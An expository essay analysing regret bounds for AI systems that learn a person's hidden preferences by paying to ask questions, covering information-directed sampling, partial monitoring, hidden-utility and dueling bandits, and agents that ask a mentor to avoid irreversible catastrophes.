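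Under an explore-then-exploit policy, the counterpart of explore-first in this setting, the agent never asks again after committing, because no arm has an expected reward below 0 and a query earns −1. It still sees the outcomes of the arm it pulls and can correct its estimate of φ, but it can't correct a wrong estimate of θ. However long it explores, it may commit to the wrong arm and then lose reward in every later round. Jeon and Van Roy compare this to current practice, in which developers gather feedback, train a model on it and deploy the model without further exploration.

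Thompson sampling never selects a query. In each round, it draws one hypothesis from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This works well in ordinary bandits because an option with an uncertain value is best in some of the draws, so the agent keeps testing it. In the alignment problem, a query earns −1 under every hypothesis, so it is never the best action.

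Jeon and Van Roy also claim that Thompson sampling picks among the arms uniformly at random in every round. This is true with two arms, but with three or more it appears to be true only until the agent has learned something about φ. Suppose arm 1 almost always gives outcome 1, while arms 2 and 3 give each outcome about half the time. Arms 2 and 3 are worth about 0.5 whatever the person prefers. Arm 1 is worth about its own θ, which is equally likely to be above or below 0.5. Thompson sampling therefore picks arm 1 in half of the rounds and each of the others in a quarter.

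The regret is still linear after this correction. The agent sees only outcomes, which carry no information about θ, so any arm it picks has an expected reward of 0.5. With 16 arms, it loses 0.30 per round, the same as any other agent that never asks.

### Information-directed sampling

To decide when a question is worth its cost, an agent has to weigh what it expects to lose against what it expects to learn. Information-directed sampling does this directly. Russo and Van Roy introduced the method in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014). In each round, the agent chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimize the information ratio,

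Γₜ = (expected loss in round t)² / (expected information from round t).

Jeon and Van Roy measure information by how much the observation is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about θ and φ. In the first round with 16 arms, a pull and a query each yield about 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The ratio is about 0.5 for a pull (0.30²/0.19) and about 17 for a query (1.80²/0.19), so the agent begins by pulling arms.

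The information a pull gives about an arm's φ falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of earlier pulls of that arm. Moving a small share q of the probability from pulls to queries raises the squared loss by a fraction of about 10q. This lowers the ratio of squared loss to information only if a query gives more than about 11 times as much information as a pull. Queries reach that threshold after about 26 pulls of each arm, so the agent asks its first question after roughly 400 rounds.

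Later questions must be more informative, relative to a pull, to be worth asking. If the agent expects to lose only 0.01 a round with its favorite arm, a query must yield about 360 times as much information as another pull. Pulls of that arm become less and less informative, so the agent does eventually ask again, but after longer and longer waits.

Russo and Van Roy's original information ratio counts only information about which action is best. Jeon and Van Roy's version for the alignment problem can lead the AI system to waste questions, because it counts any information about θ and φ. That includes information about the person's preferences about an arm that gives each outcome half the time, even though those preferences can't affect the arm's value.

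The regret bound follows from the definition of the ratio. The expected loss in a round is the square root of the ratio times the information, and summing over rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

R(π, T) ≤ √(sum of the expected ratios) × √(total information).

Jeon and Van Roy show that the total information is at most |A| ln(4T), where |A| is the number of arms and queries together. They bound the sum of the ratios by 33√(|A|T³), so the regret of information-directed sampling is at most

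√(33 ln(4T)) × |A|^(3/4) × T^(3/4).

This bound is sublinear but very loose. With 16 arms, |A| is 32, and the bound takes about four trillion rounds to fall below the loss from never asking.

A better bound follows from the paper's appendix. To bound the ratios, Jeon and Van Roy compare information-directed sampling with a simpler agent that picks an arm by Thompson sampling and then, with a small probability ε, asks about the arm instead of pulling it. For long horizons, they set ε to the square root of |A|/T. Using the cube root instead would give a bound of √(33 ln(4T)) × |A|^(5/6) × T^(2/3), which falls below the loss from never asking after about 4.5 billion rounds.

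The same argument bounds the simpler agent's regret. The proofs therefore show an advantage over Thompson sampling that never asks questions, but not over Thompson sampling with a small share of queries added.

Jeon and Van Roy simulated 10 random problems with 16 arms to compare information-directed sampling with the two explore-then-exploit policies. Information-directed sampling had lower regret, and its average regret, plotted on logarithmic axes, eventually grew about as fast as √t. They conjecture that its regret is on the order of √(|A|T), as it is in the ordinary bandit.

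This is weak evidence for a growth rate. Ten problems is a small sample when a rare bad start can dominate the average, and a slope that looks steady on a plot may change at longer horizons. The problems were also drawn from the prior that the agent assumes, and a designer could not count on real users to match that prior. The comparison did not include Thompson sampling with added queries or an exploration phase chosen to suit the horizon.

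### Exploring for longer when the horizon is longer

The linear regret result for explore-then-exploit assumes that the length of exploration, τ, stays fixed as the number of rounds, T, grows. But a designer who expects ten million rounds can choose a larger τ than one who expects ten thousand.

Half of the exploration rounds are pulls and half are queries, so exploring loses about 1.05 a round on average, or roughly τ in total. The errors in the agent's estimates shrink like 1/√τ. In the worst case, the two best arms differ by about the size of these errors, so the agent often picks the wrong one and loses on the order of 1/√τ in every later round. Leaving out constants, the total is

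τ + T/√τ.

Total regret is smallest when τ is on the order of T^(2/3), and it is then also on the order of T^(2/3). This is sublinear and lower than the T^(3/4) that Jeon and Van Roy prove for information-directed sampling.

The agent doesn't need to know T in advance. It can plan for 1,000 rounds, then 2,000, then 4,000, exploring again at the start of each block. Because the blocks double in length, the total regret is at most about 2.7 times the regret from the last full block. Jeon and Van Roy's criticism that periodically repeating explore-then-exploit is highly suboptimal holds for fixed intervals, but not for blocks of growing length.

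Explore-first policies have a T^(2/3) regret rate both in the ordinary bandit and when questions cost something. Adaptive policies reach √T in the ordinary bandit, but they don't improve the worst-case rate when questions cost something.

### What partial monitoring says about the worst case

Partial monitoring is the general theory of learning from incomplete feedback. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) defines it as a repeated game in which the learner chooses an action and the environment produces an outcome. The action and outcome together determine a loss and a feedback signal, which need not reveal the loss. The beta-Bernoulli problem has this structure because an arm's outcome reveals neither the reward nor the preference behind it.

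The main result of the theory is that worst-case regret in these games can grow at only four rates. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) proves this for games with finitely many actions in which rewards and average observations are linear functions of the unknowns. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completes the classification for finite games against an adversary and corrects a minor error in a proof by Bartók and colleagues.

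| Class | What the agent can learn | Worst-case regret | At T = 1,000,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Nothing needed, as one action is always best | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | It can compare the leading actions cheaply | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | It can compare them only through costly actions | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | It can't compare some of them at all | T | 1,000,000 |

The ordinary bandit problem is easy because the agent can compare two good options by playing them. When the reward is hidden, the problem is hopeless if the agent can't ask questions, and hard if it can ask them but each one carries a penalty.

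Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference between easy and hard with two arms that are close in value. In the ordinary bandit, learning which is better costs only about 1/Δ, because each trial of the worse arm loses no more than the gap Δ. When each of the 1/Δ² or so observations has a fixed price, learning costs about 1/Δ². Since the agent can also give up and pick either arm, its regret is on the order of

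min(1/Δ², ΔT).

The two amounts both equal T^(2/3) when Δ = T^(−1/3). At a million rounds, the hardest gap is 0.01, and the regret is about 10,000, ignoring constants. For the ordinary bandit, the corresponding expression is min(1/Δ, ΔT), which has a maximum value of √T, or 1,000 for the same number of rounds.

The alignment problem includes this two-arm case. Suppose both arms always give outcome 1 and the agent knows it. Each arm is then worth its value of θ, and the agent can learn only from queries because pulling an arm reveals nothing. No policy's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than T^(2/3).

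The cost of each question affects the constant in the regret bound but not the exponent on T, the number of rounds. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) builds on a lower bound of the form (cK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for a learner that faces an adversary and chooses among K options, where each observation costs c. Dividing c by eight therefore only halves this bound.

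The theory also explains why a bound based on the squared information ratio works poorly when questions are costly. Suppose the agent can't yet tell apart two arms that differ by Δ. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² answers, so each answer yields information on the order of Δ². If the agent asks with probability p, it loses about Δ + p per round and gains about pΔ² in information. With p = Δ, the squared loss divided by the information is 4/Δ, which grows without limit as Δ shrinks, while the cubed loss divided by the information stays at 8.

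*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) shows that, up to logarithms, a bounded squared ratio gives regret on the order of √T and a bounded cubed ratio gives T^(2/3). It also uses an earlier result that the policy that minimizes the squared ratio has a cubed ratio at most twice the smallest possible. Information-directed sampling therefore comes close to the best worst-case rate in both easy and hard games without being told which kind it is playing.

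Their theorem doesn't directly cover the beta-Bernoulli problem. It requires the average reward to be linear in the unknowns, and here the reward depends on the product of φ and θ. If the agent already knows φ, the reward is linear in θ and the theorem applies.

### Average regret can be much lower

The T^(2/3) lower bound applies to the worst case, while Jeon and Van Roy's square-root conjecture concerns regret averaged over a prior, so the bound does not refute the conjecture. At a million rounds, the worst case occurs when the two best arms are about 0.01 apart. With 16 arms drawn from Jeon and Van Roy's prior, the best arm leads by less than 0.01 in about 9% of problems. For most users, the agent can identify the best arm with far fewer questions than in the worst case.

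The average regret of explore-then-exploit shows how much this matters. After τ rounds of exploration, a wrong choice is likely only if the gap is below about 1/√τ. A gap that small has a probability on the order of 1/√τ, and the choice then loses at most about 1/√τ a round. The average loss per round after exploration is therefore on the order of 1/τ, and the total is on the order of

τ + T/τ,

which is smallest when τ is on the order of √T. Explore-then-exploit thus reaches the square-root rate on the measure of regret that Jeon and Van Roy use, provided its length suits the horizon. For 16 arms and a million rounds, the rough estimates above suggest exploring for about 4,000 rounds, with a total loss between 8,000 and 9,000. By the same calculation, the two lengths in the simulation suit horizons of about 600,000 and 15 million rounds.

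An agent that stops asking as soon as the answer is clear should do better still. If gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of min(1/Δ², ΔT) is about 1.5 × T^(1/3), which is 150 at a million rounds. Constants and logarithms would raise that figure considerably, but the exponent is below one half. The square-root conjecture is therefore plausible as an upper bound, though √T may not be the best achievable rate. Regret can still be on the order of T^(2/3) for a user whose two best arms are very close in value, because the prior makes such users uncommon but does not rule them out.

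### Earlier work on paying for feedback

Jeon and Van Roy contribute a regret analysis of a setting that combines unknown preferences, unknown outcomes and query costs. Their conclusion that nobody had previously addressed either the joint exploration of environment and preferences or the accounting of cumulative regret is too broad. Chan and colleagues had already defined cumulative regret for a robot that never sees the human's reward, though without query costs. Jeon and Van Roy also build on the hidden-utility bandit from *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), which has all three features, although its objective is discounted reward.

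Krueger and colleagues, who first presented their work at a workshop in 2016, went further on the cost of questions. In their model, the agent pulls an arm in every round and sees the reward only if it pays c. Expected regret is

E[Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ)],

where Rₜ is the reward in round t and Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays and 0 otherwise. They placed this problem in the hard class, with a worst-case rate of T^(2/3), and pointed out that Thompson sampling can't tell an agent when to ask. They also tested rules for buying feedback when an agent's actions affect later situations. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, continued that work with a method that plans by simulating possible futures.

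Jeon and Van Roy attribute the failure of explore-then-exploit partly to its exploring only finitely often. This is in some tension with Krueger and colleagues' conclusion that the best strategy for a known horizon is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If the agent skips a question, it knows no more in the next round and has fewer rounds left to use an answer, so a question that wasn't worth asking before can't become worth asking later.

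This argument doesn't fully apply to the alignment problem, where pulling an arm still reveals something about φ. The agent might discover that an arm it had dismissed gives outcome 1 far more often than it thought, which could make a question about that arm worthwhile. But for a known horizon, the main weakness of explore-then-exploit seems to be that the agent decides when to stop exploring before it sees any answers.

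Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that uses the data to decide when the agent should stop asking questions. The agent estimates how many more answers it would take to change its estimate of which arm is best. It keeps asking only while the cost of those answers is below some multiple of the loss it expects if it commits to an arm now. They tested the rule in simulations of 10,000 rounds, with query costs of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the other methods, but its performance depended less on the query cost.

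## What the agent is compared with

Regret is the difference between the agent's total reward and a comparator's, so it can't be calculated until someone chooses the comparator. An illustration from Freedman and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. One arm gives apples, worth 8 to the user, and the other gives bananas, worth 2. The agent sees the fruit but not its value. It pulls each arm once, spends the third round asking which fruit is better, and takes apples from then on. If a question earns nothing, the agent earns 8 + 2 + 0 + 7 × 8 = 66 over ten rounds.

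An all-knowing agent would take apples every time and earn 80, so the regret against it is 14. The best possible learner starts out knowing only what the agent did, so it would earn less. Suppose both know from the start that each arm always gives the same fruit, that the arms differ, that one fruit is worth 8 and the other 2, and that the answer will be correct. One pull then reveals what both arms give. The best learner pulls once, asks once and takes the better fruit in the other eight rounds, for an average of 5 + 0 + 8 × 8 = 69. The regret against it is only 3, which the agent lost by making an unnecessary second pull.

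### An all-knowing agent or the best learner

Bandit theorists usually compare the agent with an all-knowing one. *Chained Information-Theoretic bounds and Tight Regret Rate for Linear Bandit Problems* (2024), for example, measures Bayesian regret against an "omniscient" agent that knows the true reward function and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Theorists call the best learner Bayes-optimal. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this learner maximizes expected reward averaged over everything it doesn't know, including how the environment works.

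*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, averaged over the prior, an agent's regret against the all-knowing agent equals the best learner's regret plus the amount by which the agent falls short of the best learner. In the fruit example, the regret of 14 is the best learner's 11 plus a shortfall of 3. The 11 comes from starting out ignorant and is the same for every agent, so both comparators rank policies in the same order for a given prior and horizon. They differ in how much of the loss they treat as avoidable.

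Over short horizons, an agent can have regret against the all-knowing agent but none against the best learner. In the 16-arm problem of Jeon and Van Roy, never asking loses about 0.30 a round to the all-knowing agent. But a query earns −1, while an arm earns an expected 0.5, so asking gives up 1.5. Since no arm is worth more than 1, the answer can add at most 0.5 in each later round. With four rounds in total, even a question in the first round leaves only three rounds to recover the loss, and the gain would always be less than 1.5. Never asking is therefore the best policy for horizons of up to four rounds. After four rounds, its regret is about 1.2 against the all-knowing agent and zero against the best learner.

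In practice, the agent takes much longer to recover what it loses by asking a question. Suppose it already knows that one arm always gives outcome 1. If it asks about that arm and the answer is 1, the arm's expected reward rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the answer is 0, the arm's expected reward falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to another arm whose expected reward is 1/2. The two answers are equally likely, so asking adds an average of 1/12 a round, and the agent needs 18 later rounds to recover the 1.5.

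At a million rounds, the choice of comparator hardly matters. By the earlier estimates, a well-timed explore-then-exploit policy loses less than 9,000 to the all-knowing agent, so the best learner loses no more than that. A policy that never asks loses about 304,000 to the all-knowing agent and at least 295,000 to the best learner. More generally, if the best learner's regret against the all-knowing agent is sublinear, any policy with linear regret against one comparator also has linear regret against the other.

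A drawback of using the best learner as a standard is that it depends on the prior, so two designers with different priors would calculate different regrets for the same behavior. Regret can also be negative for an individual user, although its average over the prior can't be. For example, an assistant that never asks questions and happens to pick the user's favorite style earns more reward than a best learner that spent some rounds asking.

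### The hidden-utility bandit

The fruit example is a small case of the hidden-utility bandit, which Freedman and colleagues designed for learning from several teachers. It has a set of items whose values the agent never sees, arms that produce items with unknown probabilities, and teachers who share the same values. In each round, the agent either pulls an arm and sees the item, or pays a teacher to compare two items picked at random. A teacher prefers item i to item j with probability

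1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j)))),

where U is the value of an item and β is the teacher's reliability. This is the Bradley–Terry model with an extra factor. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very large β almost always picks the better item. The agent maximizes a discounted total, in which a reward t rounds from now counts γᵗ times as much as one today.

Freedman and colleagues argue that measuring regret against an agent that always pulls the best arm is insufficient here, because it ignores the value and cost of asking teachers. They call the Bayes-optimal policy the natural comparator, since it also asks teachers when an answer is worth the cost.

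The objection is only partly right, because asking a question does add to regret as Jeon and Van Roy define it. But their measure doesn't distinguish necessary questions from wasted ones, since the all-knowing agent asks neither. In the fruit example, the question adds 8 to the regret even though no learner could have done without it.

The main argument for the all-knowing comparator is that a designer can compute its reward. In a simulation with 16 arms, that reward is the largest of 16 known numbers. To find the best learner's reward, the designer has to plan for every possible sequence of actions and observations. With 32 actions and two possible observations for each, there are about 10¹⁸ sequences after ten rounds. In ordinary bandits with independent arms, the Gittins index reduces the problem to computing one score per arm. Jeon and Van Roy say their problem doesn't meet the conditions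 for computing these indices efficiently, and they leave the best achievable performance to future work.

If an agent's regret against the all-knowing comparator grows sublinearly, its average reward per round eventually comes close to what it would have earned had it known everything from the start. Sublinear regret against an approximate best learner doesn't guarantee this, because a poor approximation may itself keep losing reward.

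Freedman and colleagues face the same computational difficulty. They treat the hidden-utility bandit as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the agent cannot observe part of the situation. Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), simulates possible futures before each decision. Its choices approach the Bayes-optimal ones as the number of simulations grows, but they have no bound on the error for a finite number of simulations. They therefore compare ATS with simpler agents in their experiments and do not measure its regret against the comparator they recommend.

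### Recommending papers and testing vaccines

In one experiment, an assistant recommends a conference to a PhD student, who then reads a paper drawn from it. The assistant can instead spend the day asking one of three professors which of two types of paper is more relevant. In Freedman and colleagues' example, application papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The first conference publishes 80% application and 20% theory papers, so its papers are worth 6.6 on average. The second publishes 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, which average 5.6.

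Knowing that application papers are better than benchmark papers is not enough to choose between these conferences. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The most reliable professor, with β = 50, picks the application paper in either case. Freedman and colleagues point out that a less reliable teacher can be more informative, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how close the values are. Their second professor, with β = 0.01, is too noisy for this to help much. She picks the application paper 50.75% of the time if it is worth 8 and 50.25% if it is worth 6, and it would take about 40,000 answers to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence.

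Freedman and colleagues ran each algorithm 25 times on each of 20 such tasks, with 1,000 rounds per run. They compared ATS with agents that pull arms and ask questions at random for 50, 100 or 200 rounds and then commit to the conference that looks best. Both kinds of agent usually found the best conference and recommended it about twice as often as an agent picking conferences at random. ATS earned the highest discounted reward and estimated the papers' values most accurately.

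Some of this advantage comes from the experiment's setup. Freedman and colleagues report a discount factor of 0.99 for this task, which puts 87% of the total weight on the first 200 rounds, so an agent that explores for that long has little left to gain. The agents with fixed schedules also relied on the second professor, who prefers an application paper to a theory paper only about 52% of the time. A hundred answers from her contain very little information, so it is hard to explain how these agents found the best conference so often. When ATS could choose when to ask but not whom, it typically failed to find the best conference. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of choosing whom to ask than for the value of choosing when to ask.

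The other experiment is a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The arms are vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, with average values of 7.5, 5.75 and 5.0. The "teachers" are a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory test, which differ in accuracy and price. An agent that picked arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward than ATS, but it never learned which vaccine was best. ATS and the agents with fixed schedules all found the best vaccine, but the fixed-schedule agents spent much more on tests.

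Freedman and colleagues suggest that the agent that never tested earned more because it avoided high testing costs. Most of that cost is the reward the agent could have earned by picking an arm that round instead. Picking arms at random earns about 6.1 a round, while a laboratory test earns −0.31, so a test loses about 6.4 by comparison, and the fee is less than 5% of that. Perfect knowledge would add only 1.4 a round, so even a single test that revealed everything would need about five more rounds to recover the loss.

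On average over the prior, the best learner does at least as well as an agent that never tests, because it could choose never to test. ATS therefore probably fell short of the best learner in the vaccine trial. The evidence is thin, because the trial had only one set of true values and 25 runs, and the difference was small.

Discounted reward also leaves out everyone vaccinated after the trial. If doctors chose among the three arms at random, each later patient would lose 1.4 on average compared with vaccine A. Including these patients would make the horizon much longer, and the best learner for that horizon would test more.

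### When the person can teach

In the hidden-utility bandit, teachers answer when asked and never change how they answer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) lets the human adapt too. The human and the robot share the human's reward, and they are compared with the optimal pair of policies, which is the best the two could do if they agreed on how to behave before the human learned her own preferences.

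In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the human maximizes the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that θ is above 0.5, so it estimates θ as 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 45.9 to her, but 50 of each would have been worth 50.

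She could have shown the robot what she wanted by making one paperclip and one staple, if they had agreed on that signal in advance. She would have lost 0.02 and gained 4.1. The regret is therefore 4.1 against an all-knowing robot and 4.08 against the optimal pair. It is zero against the best response to what she actually did, because no robot with the same information and prior could have done better. A designer who can change only the robot should use the best response as the comparator. The optimal pair makes sense if the designer can also change how people give feedback, for example by adding a button for "I like both".

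Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as an expert would act alone is not, in general, part of an optimal pair of policies. They also reduce the game to a single-agent POMDP in which the robot needs to remember only the current situation and its beliefs about the reward, though such problems are still hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and relaxes the assumption that the human is fully rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the human still teaches, and the robot obtains more reward for her because of it. Jeon and Van Roy object that this framing tends to confine researchers to algorithms that approximately solve POMDPs, which practitioners rarely use even for simple bandits because they scale poorly.

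### When a mistake cannot be undone

All of these comparisons assume that an agent can recover from a bad choice. Suppose instead that it faces two buttons. The safe one gives a reward of 1 and leaves everything as it was. The fatal one gives 0 and ends the run, so every later round also gives 0. The agent doesn't know which is which.

Let p be the probability that an unaided agent presses the left button first. If the left button is fatal, the agent's expected regret over T rounds against the all-knowing agent is at least p × T. If the right button is fatal, it is at least (1 − p) × T. Whatever p is, one of these bounds is at least T/2, so no unaided agent can guarantee sublinear regret. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar example and calls a state that causes such permanent losses a trap. Continued exploration increases the risk. An agent that presses a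 random button in 1% of rounds has a 0.5% chance per round of pressing the fatal one this way, and after 1,000 rounds it has almost certainly done so.

Here, the comparators give very different regrets, even over long horizons. For 10,000 rounds and an agent that picks its first button by tossing a coin and keeps pressing it if it survives:

| Comparator | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| All-knowing agent | 5,000 |
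| Best unaided learner | 0 |
| Best action from wherever the agent already is | 0.5 |

Every unaided agent has linear regret against the all-knowing comparator in at least one of the two cases, so this comparison can't be used to identify a good agent. The best unaided learner also has to guess, so the coin-tossing agent has no regret against it, even though half of its runs end immediately. In the last row, the agent loses 1 when it presses the fatal button and nothing afterwards, because all later actions are equally bad. Several existing guarantees use this last kind of comparison. Others assume that there are no traps or that someone resets the agent from time to time.

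To do better, the agent needs information that it can't safely get by trial and error, such as advice from a person who knows what the buttons do. In Kosoy's model, the agent can delegate any round to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The agent is still compared with the best policy for the true environment. In every situation, the advisor must avoid actions that destroy long-run value and must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε.

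The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It regularly picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before it takes an action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. With the two buttons, it delegates the first round, sees which button she presses, and never needs to delegate again.

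Kosoy uses discounted reward, so the effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ). Regret grows at most on the order of H^(3/4), and the number of delegations at most on the order of H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, H = 10,000 gives bounds of 1,000 on regret and 10 on delegations. The agent can end up performing much better than its advisor, who may act optimally only occasionally.

However, the regret bound has large constants. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, it falls below the highest possible regret only when H exceeds about 28 million, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The theorem also requires a finite number of situations, but an assistant that works with people rarely sees exactly the same situation twice.

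### A mentor as the comparator

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) compares the agent with its mentor instead of the optimal policy. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

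Sublinear regret in the sum of payoffs is too weak a goal when the agent has to survive every round. An agent that adds a 1% risk of catastrophe in each of T = 10,000 rounds has a summed regret of 100, or √T. That would be respectable in a bandit problem, but the agent's chance of surviving every round is practically zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to go to zero as the horizon grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

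The agent never sees its payoffs, because nobody observes the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. It has to rely on similarity between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor recommended an action in situation x′, taking it in situation x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′. They call this assumption local generalization.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that worst-case regret goes to 1 as the number of rounds grows, for any algorithm that asks in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. They divide the situations, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections and let the right action in each be independent of the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 31,600 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent can ask about at most about 3% of the sections and guesses in the rest, so it is wrong in nearly half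 the rounds. With L = 1, each wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 126,000, but the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is about 2%, while the mentor is certain to survive.

Guarantees become possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps weights on the candidate policies and updates them by asking the mentor at random times. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. The random questions make mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from the mistakes that remain. If a single number describes each situation, the total regret over T rounds is on the order of T^(−1/3), with on the order of T^(5/6) questions. For a million rounds, that is a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions,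 ignoring constants and logarithms.

An assistant could avoid disaster by doing very little, but it would not be useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the method to agents that must also earn reward. They start the mentor and the agent in the same situation, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards. If the agent presses the fatal button, its regret therefore includes the reward the mentor would have earned in every later round.

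Over a million rounds, with each situation described by one number, the new version asks roughly 32,000 random questions and makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake adds a risk of at most about 0.001, for a total of 0.032. A wrong action can take the agent off the mentor's path for the rest of the run, so a risk of 0.032 can reduce the total reward by up to 0.032 × 1,000,000 = 32,000. In general, the regret in reward over T rounds is at most T + 1 times the total added risk, which is why the added risk has to go to zero.

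If n numbers describe each situation, then ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

| Numbers per situation | Questions in a million rounds | How much longer the horizon must be to halve the share of rounds with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 3 | 180,000 | 256 times |
| 10 | 530,000 | 4.2 million times |

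Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The agent starts with no data and learns only from the mentor, so its questions have to cover the whole space of situations. They suggest that a set of earlier examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

### What the guarantees assume of the mentor

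Kosoy's advisor may be mediocre but must never enter a trap. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor of any quality, but their guarantee is weak if the mentor is unsafe. If she runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 in each round, her chance of surviving 100,000 rounds is about 0.00005, so an agent that causes a catastrophe at once has a regret of only 0.00005. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

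The mentor also has to be available in every round and answer before the agent acts. In both models by Plaut and colleagues, she always gives the same answer in the same situation, so the models don't cover a doctor who makes more errors at the end of a long shift. The agent must measure exactly how far each new situation is from the earlier ones. The 2025 paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

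Neither paper counts questions toward regret. Plaut and colleagues count them separately because it is unclear how to weigh them against reward. Adding a fixed penalty per question to regret would leave the growth rate in the 2025 paper unchanged, since the bounds on regret and questions have the same exponent, but the total would still be large. At a penalty of 1.5, the reward forgone per query in the 16-arm problem, 32,000 questions would add 48,000 to regret, more than the 32,000 the agent loses in reward.

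When the mentor is the user herself, the agent is compared with what she would have done on her own. This standard is sensible for driving her car, since she knows how to avoid a crash, but poor for preparing her tax return if she wants help because she can't do it herself.

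## Regret when people only compare options

Every comparator so far earns a numerical reward, even if nobody observes it. When people can only say which of two options they prefer, theorists define regret in terms of those choices instead. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) introduced the standard setting. In each round, the agent shows a person two options, possibly the same one twice, and the person says which is better. The answers are noisy, but option i beats option j with a fixed probability q(i, j).

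The main example is a search engine on a company's intranet, which comes with K ranking methods and has to find the one that suits the employees. It merges the results of two methods into one list, and the employees' clicks show which method's results they prefer, so nobody has to rate a result on a scale.

If one option is best, the gap of any other option i is how much more often than half the time the best option would beat it:

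Δ(i) = q(best, i) − 1/2.

A gap of 0.07 means that people would prefer the best option to the other one 57% of the time. An option compared with itself wins half the time, so the best option has a gap of zero.

### Average, strong and weak regret

Each round has two options, each with its own gap. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021) lists three ways to combine the gaps. Average regret is their mean, strong regret is the larger one, and weak regret is the smaller one. The names vary between papers. For example, Yue and colleagues use "strong regret" for the sum of the gaps, which is twice the average.

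The user's average rewards are 0.8 for worked examples, 0.5 for brief answers and 0.3 for lists of links. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she prefers a worked example to a brief answer 57% of the time and to a list of links 62% of the time, so the gaps from 50% are 0.07 and 0.12. Four rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Options shown | Average | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief answer, links | 0.095 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
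| 2 | Worked example, links | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 3 | Worked example, brief answer | 0.035 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 4 | Worked example, worked example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Average regret suits the intranet search, where employees get a mixture of both methods' results. Strong regret suits cases where one bad option makes the whole round bad, such as a robot that tries two ways of lifting a patient before asking which was more comfortable. Weak regret suits an assistant that shows two drafts and lets the user keep the better one.

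Weak regret assumes that she keeps the better one. In round 2, she picks the links 38% of the time. If links are more useful to her on those days, she loses nothing, but if she is misjudging the answers, weak regret leaves out a loss. None of the three forms of regret includes the time she spends reading two answers instead of one.

The form of regret also affects how fast the total grows. Yue and colleagues bound expected average regret by a multiple of (K/Δ) × log T, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best options, and prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. As in the ordinary bandit, trying a worse option adds only its gap to the total, so comparisons add much less regret than questions that each add a fixed amount.

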